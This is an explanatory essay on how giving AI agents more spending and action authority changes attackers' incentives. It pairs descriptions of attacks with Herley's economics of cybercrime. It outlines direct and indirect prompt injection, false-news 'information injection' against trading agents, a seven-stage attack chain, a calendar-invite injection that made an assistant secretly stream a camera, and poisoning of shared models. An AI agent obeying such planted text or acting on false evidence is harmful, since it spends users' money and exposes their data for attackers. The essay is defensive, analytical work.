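# How giving AI agents more authority changes the incentives of attackers

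## What an AI agent is allowed to do, and how attackers take it over

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. A chatbot with no tools can tell someone which flight is cheapest, but an agent can also book it, because its user has linked it to a browser, an email account and a way to pay. Users tend to give an agent a goal without specifying how to reach it. In *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), the security researcher Dykstra writes that agents may split a goal into smaller tasks, choose tools for each one and revise the plan along the way. As of late 2026, such agents read email, buy goods, trade shares and change computer code.

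An agent acts with its user's permissions, so anyone who hijacks it, meaning they get it to act for them, can use those permissions too. Criminals could already get into the same accounts in other ways, such as by stealing passwords or infecting computers. A hijacked agent's value to them depends on what its user has let it do, which varies greatly between agents.

### Authority and autonomy

Delegated authority is the set of accounts, money, data and systems that an agent may use for its user. Autonomy is the share of its actions that no person reviews before they take effect. A user can increase either one without changing the other, though people who call an agent "powerful" usually mean some mixture of the two.

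Suppose the owner of a small bakery lets an agent read the firm's email and summarise it for her. Someone who hijacks this agent can make it misreport a message or leave one out, but can do little else as long as the agent has no way to send anything.

Next she lets it draft payments to suppliers in the firm's bank account, and she approves each one herself. The agent has more authority because it can now access the bank account, but it has no autonomy over money. An attacker can get a false invoice into the queue but still has to get it past the owner.

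Some months later she tires of approving flour bills and lets the agent pay anything under $500 without asking. The agent has access to the same bank account as before, but it now pays a false invoice for $480 without anyone checking, and perhaps another the week after.

The last two settings are less distinct than they sound. If the owner approves forty drafts a week without opening the invoices, her agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings give it.

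Companies already sell agents at different points on this range. In November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets its agents buy things. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent pays without access to the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent therefore has real authority to buy but almost no autonomy. Steele adds that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchase over time.

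The share-trading company Robinhood gives its customers separate controls for an agent's authority and its autonomy. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that each agent gets a dedicated trading account and that customers can cap how much it trades at a time. Both measures limit the agent's authority. Customers can also choose to limit its autonomy by requiring it to seek approval before each transaction. If they don't, the agent can run a strategy overnight and the customer can find out in the morning what it bought.

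If the bakery owner had hired a bookkeeper instead, swindlers could have sent the bookkeeper false invoices too. Dykstra answers this objection with several reasons why delegating to software is different. The most useful one to an attacker is that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer the agent, whereas misleading a colleague takes social engineering (deceiving a person into helping), which firms recognise as an attack and train their staff against. Dykstra considers the route through an agent's inputs larger, easier to reach and less familiar to defenders. Agents also work too fast for the meetings, sign-offs and audits that firms built around human output. Without concluding that delegating to people is safe, Dykstra argues that it comes with habits of accountability that software lacks unless someone builds them in.

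### How attackers get in

Inputs can steer an agent because its language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the tokens that should follow. The developer's standing rules, the user's request and an email the agent has just fetched all arrive in that sequence.

Conventional software keeps its instructions apart from the data it works on. If someone types "delete" into a spreadsheet cell, the spreadsheet stores the word without deleting anything. Schneier, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, point out that language models have no such boundary in their architecture and conclude that nobody can fix the problem in current models. They overstate slightly when they write that a planted instruction carries the same authority as a system command. Developers can label the parts of a model's input and train the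 model to favour its user's part, and models often ignore planted commands. But this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that gets round it.

Attackers exploit the weakness through prompt injection (a prompt is the text someone gives a model to work from). In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the agent. For example, a visitor to a shop's website might get its support agent to answer every question in rhyme. This works only if the attacker can talk to the agent, so it mainly threatens agents that serve the public.

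In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent will read as it works, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. For example, the writer of a recipe page might include a line that gets any agent summarising the recipe to add a joke about cats. This form matters most for agents that work for private people, because every agent that opens the page reads the line and the attacker doesn't need to know who the victim is. Schneier and colleagues note that images and audio files can also carry such instructions if a model can process them.

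In a false-evidence attack, the attacker gives the agent false facts instead of instructions. By following its own rules, the agent then makes the choice the attacker wants. For example, an agent told to move a picnic indoors in wet weather will move it if a prankster posts a false forecast of rain.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) study this attack, which they call "information injection", on agents that trade shares. They assume a very weak attacker who can only post text on public channels that the agent's news feed picks up. The attacker doesn't know the agent's model or instructions and has no money to move the market. A trading agent's job is to treat news as evidence and act on it, including the kind of news an attacker might make up, such as a report that a chief executive has been arrested.

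A filter that looks for suspicious commands therefore finds nothing in the false report. Wang and Saxena argue that no defence can tell the invented arrest from a real one by its content alone. The defender has to know where the report came from or take into account the agent's own position in the market. In their tests, false news changed the agent's trade more than four times as often as injected instructions did.

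People fall for false evidence too. Wang and Saxena recall that in April 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 index of American shares had lost an estimated $136 billion. The hackers needed control of an account that traders trusted, and a supervised trading desk had those three minutes to spot the fake. An agent that trades on its own may act immediately on a post from an unknown account.

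Schneier and colleagues divide a full attack on an agent into seven stages, modeled on attacks by older kinds of malware. First, the attacker gets text in front of the agent. That text then bypasses the model's safety training, gets the agent to reveal which accounts and services it can reach, and is saved somewhere the agent will read again, such as its long-term memory or a mail archive. From there, it can make the agent fetch new instructions over the internet, and it can spread to other people's agents. In the last stage, the attacker takes data or money or gains control of a machine.

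In one demonstration, researchers placed instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked an assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant started a video call that secretly streamed the victim's camera. Neither this attack nor the paper's other detailed example, a self-copying email, included all seven stages. The scheme is better read as a description of what attackers could do than of what they usually do.

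Attackers using older malicious software generally study a target before they break in. Schneier and colleagues observe that in attacks on AI agents, the study comes after entry, and the victim's own agent does it. This saves attackers effort, because they can send the same text to many agents without knowing what any of them is allowed to do, and learn afterwards which ones have access to a bank account.

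### How much people already delegate

Until 2026, few people outside the software industry had an agent worth hijacking. OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* for Fortune. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published the same day, adds that the agents are now on by default for its large corporate customers.

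Each Dot also has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). With permission, a Dot can fill in the user's saved website logins, though the user still approves every purchase. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses so that people can copy them into a thread about scheduling. Unless OpenAI restricts who can write to those addresses, this would give strangers one more way to put text in front of an agent.

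Meta's rival agent, Muse, has spread faster. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in October that shopping is the most common use and that the average purchase is over $200. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that purchases so far exceeded expectations that Meta had to arrange higher credit limits with its payment processor in the first week.

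The number of accounts overstates use. Zuckerberg said a quarter of the people who had adopted Muse used it daily. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* describes internal data from some weeks after the launch, which showed a little over 3 million people giving the agent at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million using it in some way. But the number of people typing prompts may understate how many agents an attacker can reach, because an agent that watches an inbox in the background keeps reading what strangers send there even in weeks when its owner doesn't prompt it.

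Share trading can involve larger sums. At the end of September, Robinhood offered agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts reports that customers had already opened over 150,000 accounts for agents, even though connecting one had required some technical skill. By then, agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. If those accounts produced all of them, each averaged about 200 a day, so the figure probably includes much more than completed trades. Customers of eToro, Public and Coinbase can also connect their own agents, as can customers of Interactive Brokers, according to Wang and Saxena.

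These figures show how many people have given agents some authority, but they are a much weaker guide to how much authority each person has given. A Muse account with no card attached counts the same as a Robinhood agent that trades overnight without confirmation.

### Attacks on agents and attackers who use AI

Discussions of AI and crime often confuse attacks on AI agents with attacks that use AI. Someone who plants a false invoice for the bakery's agent to pay is attacking an agent, and may well have written the invoice without using AI. Using a language model to write a thousand tailored emails to human bookkeepers is an attack on people with the help of AI, and it doesn't require the victims to have an agent.

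The bakery owner created the opportunity for the first of these crimes by giving her agent access to her bank account. Attackers' own use of AI also matters, because it lowers their costs. Wang and Saxena note that fabricated content is now essentially free to produce at scale. An attack that lost money when a person had to write every message may turn a profit once software writes them, even if the victims' agents have no more authority than before.

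How attackers will respond as users give agents more authority is still an open question. Their payoff, the scale of their attacks and their choice of targets could each change differently. Raising the bakery's limit from $500 to $5,000 increases what a thief could take in a single payment, but the thief still has to turn that payment into money that the bank cannot claw back. A line on a web page takes the same effort to write whether ten agents read it or ten million, but those agents run on different models, with different permissions and different owners supervising them. Attackers might seek out the few agents with the most authority, or they might take whatever a single low-effort attack brings in, in which case the bakery's money for flour is at risk even if nobody targeted the bakery.

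## Economic theory: why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users protect themselves badly, yet in any given year most of them come to no harm. This was already a puzzle around 2010, when about two billion people were online. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 14% had never changed their banking password. It also cites estimates that fewer than 5% of users lost control of an account each year. Herley (2009) estimated that phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, directly cost the average user less than a dollar a year.

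These figures still amount to a large problem, since five percent of two billion people is 100 million. But they are far lower than the usual model of security would suggest. Textbooks tend to describe one defender, Alice, facing one attacker, Mallory, who keeps trying until something works. In that model Alice is only as safe as her weakest point, so blocking ninety-nine attacks out of a hundred protects her no better than blocking none.

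In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that there are too few attackers for this picture to hold for everyone. Even two million criminals, about a third of the number of software developers in the world at the time, would each have had a thousand users to attack. But one criminal with a good program can reach millions of people, so the number of criminals doesn't by itself limit how many people can be attacked. The rest of the theory is about which parts of a crime a program can do cheaply.

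### The profit condition

Someone who attacks for money needs the attacks to bring in more than they cost. Herley writes this as

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The average covers every attempt, including the failures. The cost covers everything the attacker spends, including the search for suitable victims beforehand and the cash-out afterwards, which means turning access to an account or system into money the attacker can keep.

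Suppose a trick takes $500 from one person in a thousand, for an average gain of 50 cents per attempt. If each attempt takes a dollar's worth of labor, the attacker spends $1,000 for every $500 stolen, so the trick loses money even though it sometimes works.

If attacks cost nothing, the condition would rule out very little, and Mallory could try everything on everyone. Herley disputes the common suggestion that this is roughly true of cybercrime. He argues that if spam were free, it would have crowded out all other internet traffic. He also doubts that a script that finds dozens of victims today will keep finding dozens more each day.

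His main reason, though, is that stolen money is hard to cash out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they notice a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password also needs money mules, people who pass the money on in a form the bank can't recall. Other stolen goods sold for even less. Criminals paid roughly $100 to $180 for a thousand infected computers, less than 20 cents each. One network of infected machines sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

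An attacker can therefore gain very little even when the victim loses a lot. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of Herley's article, discusses the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan thought he had been lucky, because they could have used his email to reach his bank. Herley thinks Honan was almost certainly wrong, and expects that anyone who tried to turn that access into money would have been disappointed.

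### Scalable and targeted attacks

Costs also differ in how they grow. Let C(N) be the total cost of attacking N people. An attack is scalable if

C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

which means that attacking twice as many people costs far less than twice as much. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on a talk by Herley, gives the example of phishing: an attacker who has the equipment to send five million emails can send ten million for almost the same money. Viruses that spread by themselves also fit the definition.

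A targeted attack takes separate effort for each victim, so the total effort grows in proportion to the number of victims. Examples include answering someone's security questions by researching where they went to school, and persuading a bookkeeper over the phone to make a bank transfer.

Herley (2010) compares mass attacks with targeted ones in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. An attacker's revenue is the number of people reached, times the share who succumb, times the average amount taken from each victim. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. Suppose it just broke even, so that sending the emails also cost $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour on each target, valued at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people for the same money. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

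Personal attention makes an attack more likely to succeed, but nowhere near 900,000 times more likely. Herley cites an experiment in which ordinary phishing emails fooled 16% of people and personalised ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. The spammer's campaign earned about 0.0008 cents per email, so even an improvement that large would add less than 0.003 cents per email, too little to pay for personalising each one by hand.

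Targeted attackers therefore have to make up the difference by taking more from each victim. This only works if a few people have much more to take than everyone else and the attacker can tell who they are. If everyone had the same savings, nobody would be worth singling out, and if the attacker couldn't tell who the rich few were, he would have to spend an hour each on many people with little to steal.

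Wealth is a fairly good basis for choosing targets, because it is concentrated and often visible. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth. That figure looks too low, but the argument holds as long as they are a minority. Everyone else is a poor target for an attacker who has to spend hours on each victim.

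Scalable attacks also have drawbacks. An email sent to millions of people also reaches defenders and other criminals, who can copy it. As more thieves collect the same passwords, the price of a password falls. A mass attacker can make up for this by sending more emails, but an attacker who works by hand still has to do the same amount of work for each victim.

### Finding the few who will pay

A viable target is someone who would succumb to an attack and yield more than the attack costs. Wealth alone doesn't make someone viable, since the richest people in the world are well known but aren't easy to rob. Target density, written d, is the share of a population who are viable targets.

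The simplest plan is to attack everyone. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a paper from 2012, works out when this pays. If each success brings a net gain of G and each failure loses C, attacking everyone makes a profit only when

d > C / (G + C)

With one viable target in every hundred people, a success has to bring in 99 times what a failure costs.

When attacking everyone doesn't pay, the attacker has to choose, using whatever signs are visible from outside, such as a person's job or postcode. These signs will miss some viable targets and point to many people who aren't viable. Let tp, the true-positive rate, be the share of viable targets the attacker goes after, and fp, the false-positive rate, the share of everyone else the attacker goes after by mistake. In a population of N people, this produces d·tp·N successes and (1 − d)·fp·N failures. If the attacker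 needs at least a share T of all attacks to succeed, then

d·tp / (d·tp + (1 − d)·fp) ≥ T

When d and T are both small, this is very nearly the same as

tp / fp ≥ T / d

In words, the signs must be at least T/d times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks. T is then 0.05 and d is 0.0001, so the signs have to be 500 times as common among viable targets. (Without the approximation it is about 526.)

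Suppose a city of a million people has 100 viable targets, and an attacker uses certain signs to identify 50 of them. For at least one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker can go after no more than 1,000 people, so the attacker can mistakenly select at most 950 of the 999,900 residents who aren't viable targets.

Few real tests are that good. Herley cites figures showing that mammograms catch about 94% of cancers and raise a false alarm for about 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5. Doctors had decades of work and millions of cases to learn from, while a criminal has to learn from past victims. When viable targets are rare, the criminal needs good signs to find them, but has to find a fair number of them to learn which signs are good.

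An attacker can usually still meet the condition by attacking only the most likely prospects, but this leaves most viable targets alone. Herley gives the example of an attacker who, when shown one viable and one non-viable target, can tell which is which 90% of the time, and whose successes earn nine times what a failure costs. The most profitable plan is to attack 82% of the viable targets if one person in 10 is viable, but only 34% if one in 100 is. A tenfold drop in the density of viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims almost 24-fold.

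The success rate an attacker needs also depends on how long their money will last without a success. Suppose each attack costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds. A large enough prize would make these attacks profitable on average. But someone who starts with $10,000 can pay for only 500 attacks, and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. After 400 failures, they have no good way to tell whether the plan is bad or they have just been unlucky. Herley concludes that attackers on a budget will choose safer attacks than the average return alone would require, which raises T and means that even fewer people are attacked.

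*Small World*, a paper on attackers who share a pool of victims, shows that competing attackers together always extract less than one would alone, and that the loss grows as target density falls.

### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

In the best-known email scam, a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and then asks for money to release it. Herley looked at a website that catalogues such emails and found that 51% placed the fortune in Nigeria and 34% in other West African countries. By then, many people associated Nigeria with this fraud. A scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would have done better to name a place like Portugal or New Jersey.

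Herley argues that the scammers weren't trying to get as many replies as possible. He doesn't accept that they were stupid. They could invent corrupt officials and wicked in-laws and write about them at length, often in a second language, so they had probably thought of lying about the country too.

Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the scammer then has to carry on a long correspondence with everyone who replies. Much of that time is wasted on people who realise, days or weeks later, that it is a scam. A ridiculous story puts these people off at the start. Those who still reply are unusually gullible, which the scammer could not otherwise have known. In the terms of the constraint above, the email pushes fp close to zero. A more believable email would catch more victims but earn less, because the scammer would waste so much time on everyone else.

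This explanation is neat, but Herley inferred it from the emails and a model, and had no scammer's accounts to check it against. *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* also gives some evidence against it, reporting that scams of this type were becoming more targeted and more believable, which increased their yield. The explanation and this evidence are compatible if a ridiculous story is profitable only when each conversation takes a lot of work and the scammer has no better way to sort the replies.

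Schneier and Raghavan's *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023) responds to Herley's result. It argues that the labour of persuading people had always limited these scams, and that language models can take over that labour, letting one scammer with a laptop run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc.*, Manish Goregaokar says that people who feel safe because they would never fall for a Nigerian prince scam should expect more sophisticated cons. Because each conversation now takes less labour, a scammer can tolerate more failures, and some people who weren't worth the trouble before become viable targets.

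Scams can take a lot of labour. In August 2026, SC Media reported on a project that uses AI personas to keep scammers talking. It had tracked more than 1,000 conversations, which lasted seven or eight days on average. A scammer who spends a week talking to someone who never pays has lost that time, but would lose very little if a program ran the conversations, even a thousand of them.

Herley had suggested using decoys like these to lower target density, which scammers depend on. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models this defence and finds that the average scam operation starts to lose money once decoys make up more than 60% of its targets. The threshold depends on what scammers pay for each turn of a conversation, so cheaper conversation would presumably raise it.

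### The sum of everyone's efforts

Suppose the bakery owner uses her dog's name as her bank password. A former employee who knows the dog's name and wants her money can get into the account. The textbook picture is right for this attacker, and the owner is only as secure as her weakest point.

A stranger attacking people in bulk is in a different position. He has never heard of her or the dog, so he has to choose one method and try it on a whole population. Florêncio and Herley write his profit, in slightly simplified notation, as

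U = (1 − s) · Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

Here s is the chance that the bank or another service stops the fraud, pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for this method, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person, and the sum runs over all N people attacked. Each person's precautions lower their own pᵢ, and so lower the total. The attacker therefore faces the average defence of the whole population against one method. Florêncio and Herley call this a "sum-of-efforts" defence.

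"Where Do All the Attacks Go?" gives the example of breaking into bank accounts by trying the name of the customer's dog as the password. It uses assumed figures: 1% of people have such a password, a script can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and it can find the bank username for 1%. Multiplied together, these rates give one bank account for every million people attacked. The method is also easy to think of, so many attackers may try it. If 100 do, they all get into the same account, and each can expect a hundredth of the money in it. If the account holds $100, each attacker can expect $1 for running the attack on a million people.

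The percentages are made up, and multiplying them assumes that the three habits are unrelated. Someone who posts their dog's name may well be careless with their username too, which would make the overlap larger. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the attacker would get into only one account in 10,000, and would have to share those accounts with everyone else who had the same idea.

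The bakery owner escapes attack despite her bad password because too few people share it for a stranger to profit from it. Even if everyone is careless, they can all escape this way as long as their weaknesses differ. Herley calculates the effect using the earlier example, in which the best plan reached 34% of viable targets. If the same targets are spread over 20 separate weaknesses, each needing its own attack, the best plan reaches only about 2%, or 17 times fewer. Conversely, people who differ in every other way become much more attractive to an attacker if they all share one flaw.

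Unlike anything a customer can do, a bank's fraud checks raise s, which reduces what attackers take from every victim, whatever method they use. Florêncio and Herley suggest that banks may gain more from improving these checks than from helping customers protect themselves.

### Where the theory runs out

This theory covers only attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude those motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those who value a particular person's assets at more than their market price. A spy reading a minister's email doesn't need a way to cash out, and a vandal may enjoy effort that a thief would avoid. Mat Honan's attackers spent hours on him and wiped his devices for no apparent financial return, which a theory based on profit doesn't explain.

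The split between scalable and targeted attacks is also too simple. *The gift of the gab* (2019) studies scammers who advertise homes to rent and correspond with would-be tenants. They fall between mass mailers and experts who might spend thousands of dollars' worth of time on one company's finance chief. The paper compares the job to that of a street hustler or market trader with working English and a stock of old scripts. The scammers weren't especially good at it. In two-thirds of their emails they didn't answer all the questions, and they didn't fit in with British culture.

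These attackers' costs rise with each victim, so by the definition they are targeted attackers. But they spend little on each victim, and they don't need very rich victims. Herley compares an hour of work with a fraction of a cent and leaves out the cases in between, where a few minutes of moderately skilled effort might bring in a month's rent.

A harder problem is that the theory can explain almost anything after the fact, since one can always say that a common attack must have been profitable and a rare one unprofitable. A proper test would measure the costs and gains first and then check what criminals do. Most of the numbers in these papers are only illustrations, because criminals seldom disclose their costs and earnings.

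Those costs and gains also change. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, as one way attackers might make money, and noted that it worked best on people without good backups. Ransomware has since become a major criminal business.

Florêncio and Herley similarly doubted that thieves could profit from reused passwords. They assumed that 1% of people with a stolen Facebook password used the same one at their bank, and that software could work out the bank username for 1% of them. A thousand stolen passwords would then give a thief a one-in-ten chance of getting into a single bank account. But many websites use the customer's email address as the username, so a thief who has the address doesn't need to work out the username. At the same rate of password reuse, the thousand passwords would open about ten accounts on such a site, a hundred times the expected number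 at the bank.

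## Economic theory: how delegated authority changes payoff, scale and targeting

A thief who hijacks agents faces the same profit condition as one who steals passwords: the average gain has to exceed the cost. What users let their agents do affects several parts of that gain, so it helps to write them out separately:

profit = N·s·p·m·L − F − c·N

Here N is the number of agents the attack reaches, and s is the share of them with usable authority, meaning permission to do something the attacker can profit from. p is the share of those authorized agents that do what the attacker wants. L is the most the attacker can take by hijacking one agent, and m is the share of that amount left after cash-out. F is the fixed cost of the attack, and c is the extra cost of reaching each agent.

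*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version for attacks on software in general: the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. Splitting the profit per victim into s, p, m and L lets us ask which of them changes when a user gives an agent more authority.

### A worked example

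The figures in this example are illustrative. An attacker plants text that 100,000 agents read. One in a hundred of these agents has authority the attacker can use, and the text hijacks one in a hundred of those, or ten agents. The attacker keeps 20% of the takings, because banks reverse some payments and accomplices take a cut. Preparing the text costs $150, about the price of a month's subscription to an attack tool on the criminal market, and reaching more agents costs nothing extra.

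If each agent can spend up to $50, the attacker steals $500 from the ten hijacks but keeps only $100, which is $50 less than the attack cost. If each can spend up to $500, the attacker keeps $1,000 and profits by $850. The attacker breaks even when the limit is $75 per agent.

The only difference in the second case is that users raised a limit. An attack that wasn't worth carrying out now brings in more than six times what it costs. The agents are equally easy to fool in both cases, so a laboratory test would give the same attack success rate.

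The other terms can also determine whether an attack is profitable. This table shows the value each term would need for the attack to break even if everything else stayed the same.

| Term | Value in the example | Break-even with a $50 limit | Break-even with a $500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (share with usable authority) | 1% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| p (success rate) | 1% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| m (share that survives cash-out) | 20% | 30% | 3% |

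With a $50 limit, the attack becomes profitable when more than 1.5% of agents have usable authority, which could happen just because more people link a card. With a $500 limit, developers would have to make agents nearly seven times harder to fool to make the attack unprofitable. Because the terms multiply, raising the spending limit tenfold cancels out the benefit of making agents ten times harder to fool.

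The example depends heavily on c being zero. If reaching each agent cost one cent, reaching all of them would cost $1,000, and the attacker would lose $150 even with the $500 limit. The example therefore fits text that agents come to and read much better than it fits an attack where the attacker has to pay for each delivery.

The break-even limit also falls as more agents read the text. With a million readers instead of 100,000, it is $7.50. So a limit that makes an attack unprofitable this year may not do so next year, even if the user changes nothing.

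The formula makes two simplifications that could matter. It treats s and p as unrelated, but the people who give their agents the most authority may also watch them most closely, or may trust them most. It also gives every agent the same limit, although limits vary a great deal, and one agent that can spend $50,000 adds as much to the expected takings as a thousand that can spend $50.

### What a single hijack is worth

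Before agents, getting into an account and using it were separate jobs. Herley reports that stolen bank passwords sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. A money mule could handle one or two transfers before the bank began to reverse them, so the number of mules a gang could recruit limited how many passwords it could use.

A thief who hijacks an agent with spending authority gains access and the means to use it in one step. The thief doesn't have to log in from an unfamiliar computer or find a buyer for the password, because the agent can already pay, send or delete. Dykstra writes that an agent becomes more valuable to attackers the more authority it has. The theft can also occur without the agent exceeding its permissions, as when a bakery's agent pays a false invoice for flour.

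This may raise m as well as L. Banks catch many thieves by looking for signs that someone other than the customer is using the account, but here the payment comes from the customer's own agent. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) treats losses on agent payments as first-party fraud, in which the authorised party causes the loss and identity checks do not help.

Srivastava and Paul, who work at Gordon AI, built a test of twenty kinds of fraud from records of real agent payments. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be but takes too much. When sellers charged 15% to 70% more than they had quoted, the detectors flagged only 3% of cases, compared with 6.5% of honest traffic, so they were no use against this fraud. Because honest prices sometimes moved by as much, a stricter detector would have refused many legitimate purchases.

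The payments in these records also cannot be reversed once they settle. If a thief could keep everything, m would be 100%, and the attack in the example would earn $350 even with the $50 limit.

However, the median payment was only $0.007. A thief who took one payment of that size per hijack would need more than 21,000 hijacks to recover $150. The records also come from just six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments. They show that people have started letting agents make irreversible payments, but there isn't much to steal there yet.

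On other payment systems, thieves still have to get the money out. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a paper on fraud rings that use fake accounts, argues that these rings can easily start more attacks but have trouble cashing out more money. The accounts and people needed to move money out don't get cheaper in bulk the way scripts and fake accounts do.

If that is right, m falls as an attack grows. Suppose the thief in the example has mules who can pass on $1,000 in total. Ten times as many readers would produce a hundred hijacks and $50,000 in takings, but the thief would still keep only $1,000, and the profit would stay at $850. The paper's argument depends on the assumption that each exit costs as much in a large operation as in a small one. Hijacked agents could weaken the argument if they gave thieves a cheaper way to move money.

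### One text, many agents

An attacker pays for a planted text only once. Wang and Saxena put the cost of each additional victim of a false news post at $0, while the value of the trades it forces grows with the number of agents on the same feed. But a planted text works mainly on agents doing the task the attacker wrote it for. When Wang and Saxena gave agents a false story about one company while the agents were deciding on another company's shares, the story changed the decision only 7% of the time.

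Attackers can also reach agents through tools and models that the agents share. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a tool in a public registry that agents at other firms find and start using. An attacker who tampered with such a tool could affect firms they had never heard of. The paper also describes poisoned data that gets into the training of a model that many organisations use to build their agents.

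Florêncio and Herley argue that careless people can escape harm as long as they are careless in different ways. A million agents built on one model have less of this protection, because they are likely to share many of the same weaknesses. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Giving the same wrong answer in a test isn't the same as falling for the same attack, but these results suggest that buying models from different companies helps less than one might hope.

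Shared weaknesses don't necessarily raise an attacker's average profit. Suppose all 1,000 agents with usable authority react identically, so that any given text has a 1% chance of fooling all of them and a 99% chance of fooling none. The average number of hijacks is still ten, but the attacker's income is less predictable, which is bad for someone on a small budget.

But an attacker can usually get access to the same model and test texts in private. At a 1% success rate, it takes 100 tries on average to find a text that works. If the agents were identical, that text would hijack all 1,000, and p would be 100% instead of 1%. Real agents differ in their instructions and in what else they have read, and the same model can respond differently to the same text, so the gain would be smaller. Still, a shared model helps the attacker most by making this private testing possible, which is much harder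 to do with a thousand different bookkeepers.

An attacker could also go after the shared model itself, for example by corrupting an update. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out when this is worth doing. They are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity. Their attacker chooses between something that K agents all depend on and a single softer target. For an attacker who cares only about money, their result comes down to attacking the shared model when

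K > (A − B + v) / M

In a hypothetical example, attacking a single target costs $5,000 and yields $20,000. Attacking a model shared by many agents costs $1.5 million, including the expected penalty for getting caught, and yields $100 per agent. The shared model becomes the better target at about 15,000 agents. If users give their agents ten times as much authority and the gain per agent rises to $1,000, about 1,500 agents are enough.

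Each new agent that runs on the same model makes a successful attack more valuable, which attracts more effort from attackers. Adding agents therefore doesn't spread risk the way adding borrowers spreads a bank's risk.

Nagaraj and Lee expect most thieves to stay with easier targets, because a thief can gain only so much from a disaster and an attack on a large part of the financial system invites retaliation. Attackers who want to cause disruption have less reason to hold back. Profit-seekers carried out most past attacks, so those attacks are a poor guide to the worst case. This argument is plausible, but it also makes the theory hard to check, and Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative.

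### Choosing victims from the inside

Carlini and colleagues write that attackers have almost always had to choose between depth and breadth, or in Herley's terms, between targeted and scalable attacks. Ransomware is a scalable attack that works because most people want their files back. Many victims have something on their computers that they would pay more to protect, but finding it used to take too much work.

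Language models can do this work cheaply. Carlini and colleagues ran them on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Without human help, a model found material that a blackmailer could use, including an executive's affair with a colleague. In a related test, searching all the emails for passwords and card numbers cost roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, or about 40 to 70 cents per employee.

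A thief who hijacks an agent may avoid even the cost of researching the victim, because the agent may already have access to its user's email, calendar and bank balance, and the user pays for its computing. The bakery owner's inbox, for example, probably contains her dog's name, which would have cost a stranger more to find than it was worth. Herley's targeted attackers had to look for people whose wealth was publicly visible, but a hijacked agent can show the thief how much money its user has.

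Cheaper research changes Herley's calculation of when attacking everyone is profitable. Suppose a success brings in a net $100 and a failure costs only the research. If researching each person takes $20 of labour, the attacker breaks even when one person in six is a viable target. If a program does the research for 50 cents, about one in 200 is enough.

Target density also rises as more agents get spending power. An agent that would fall for a trick isn't a viable target while it has nothing to spend, but it can become one once its user links a card. As in Herley's example, the number of victims then grows faster than the density, because the attacker can also profitably attack a larger share of the viable targets.

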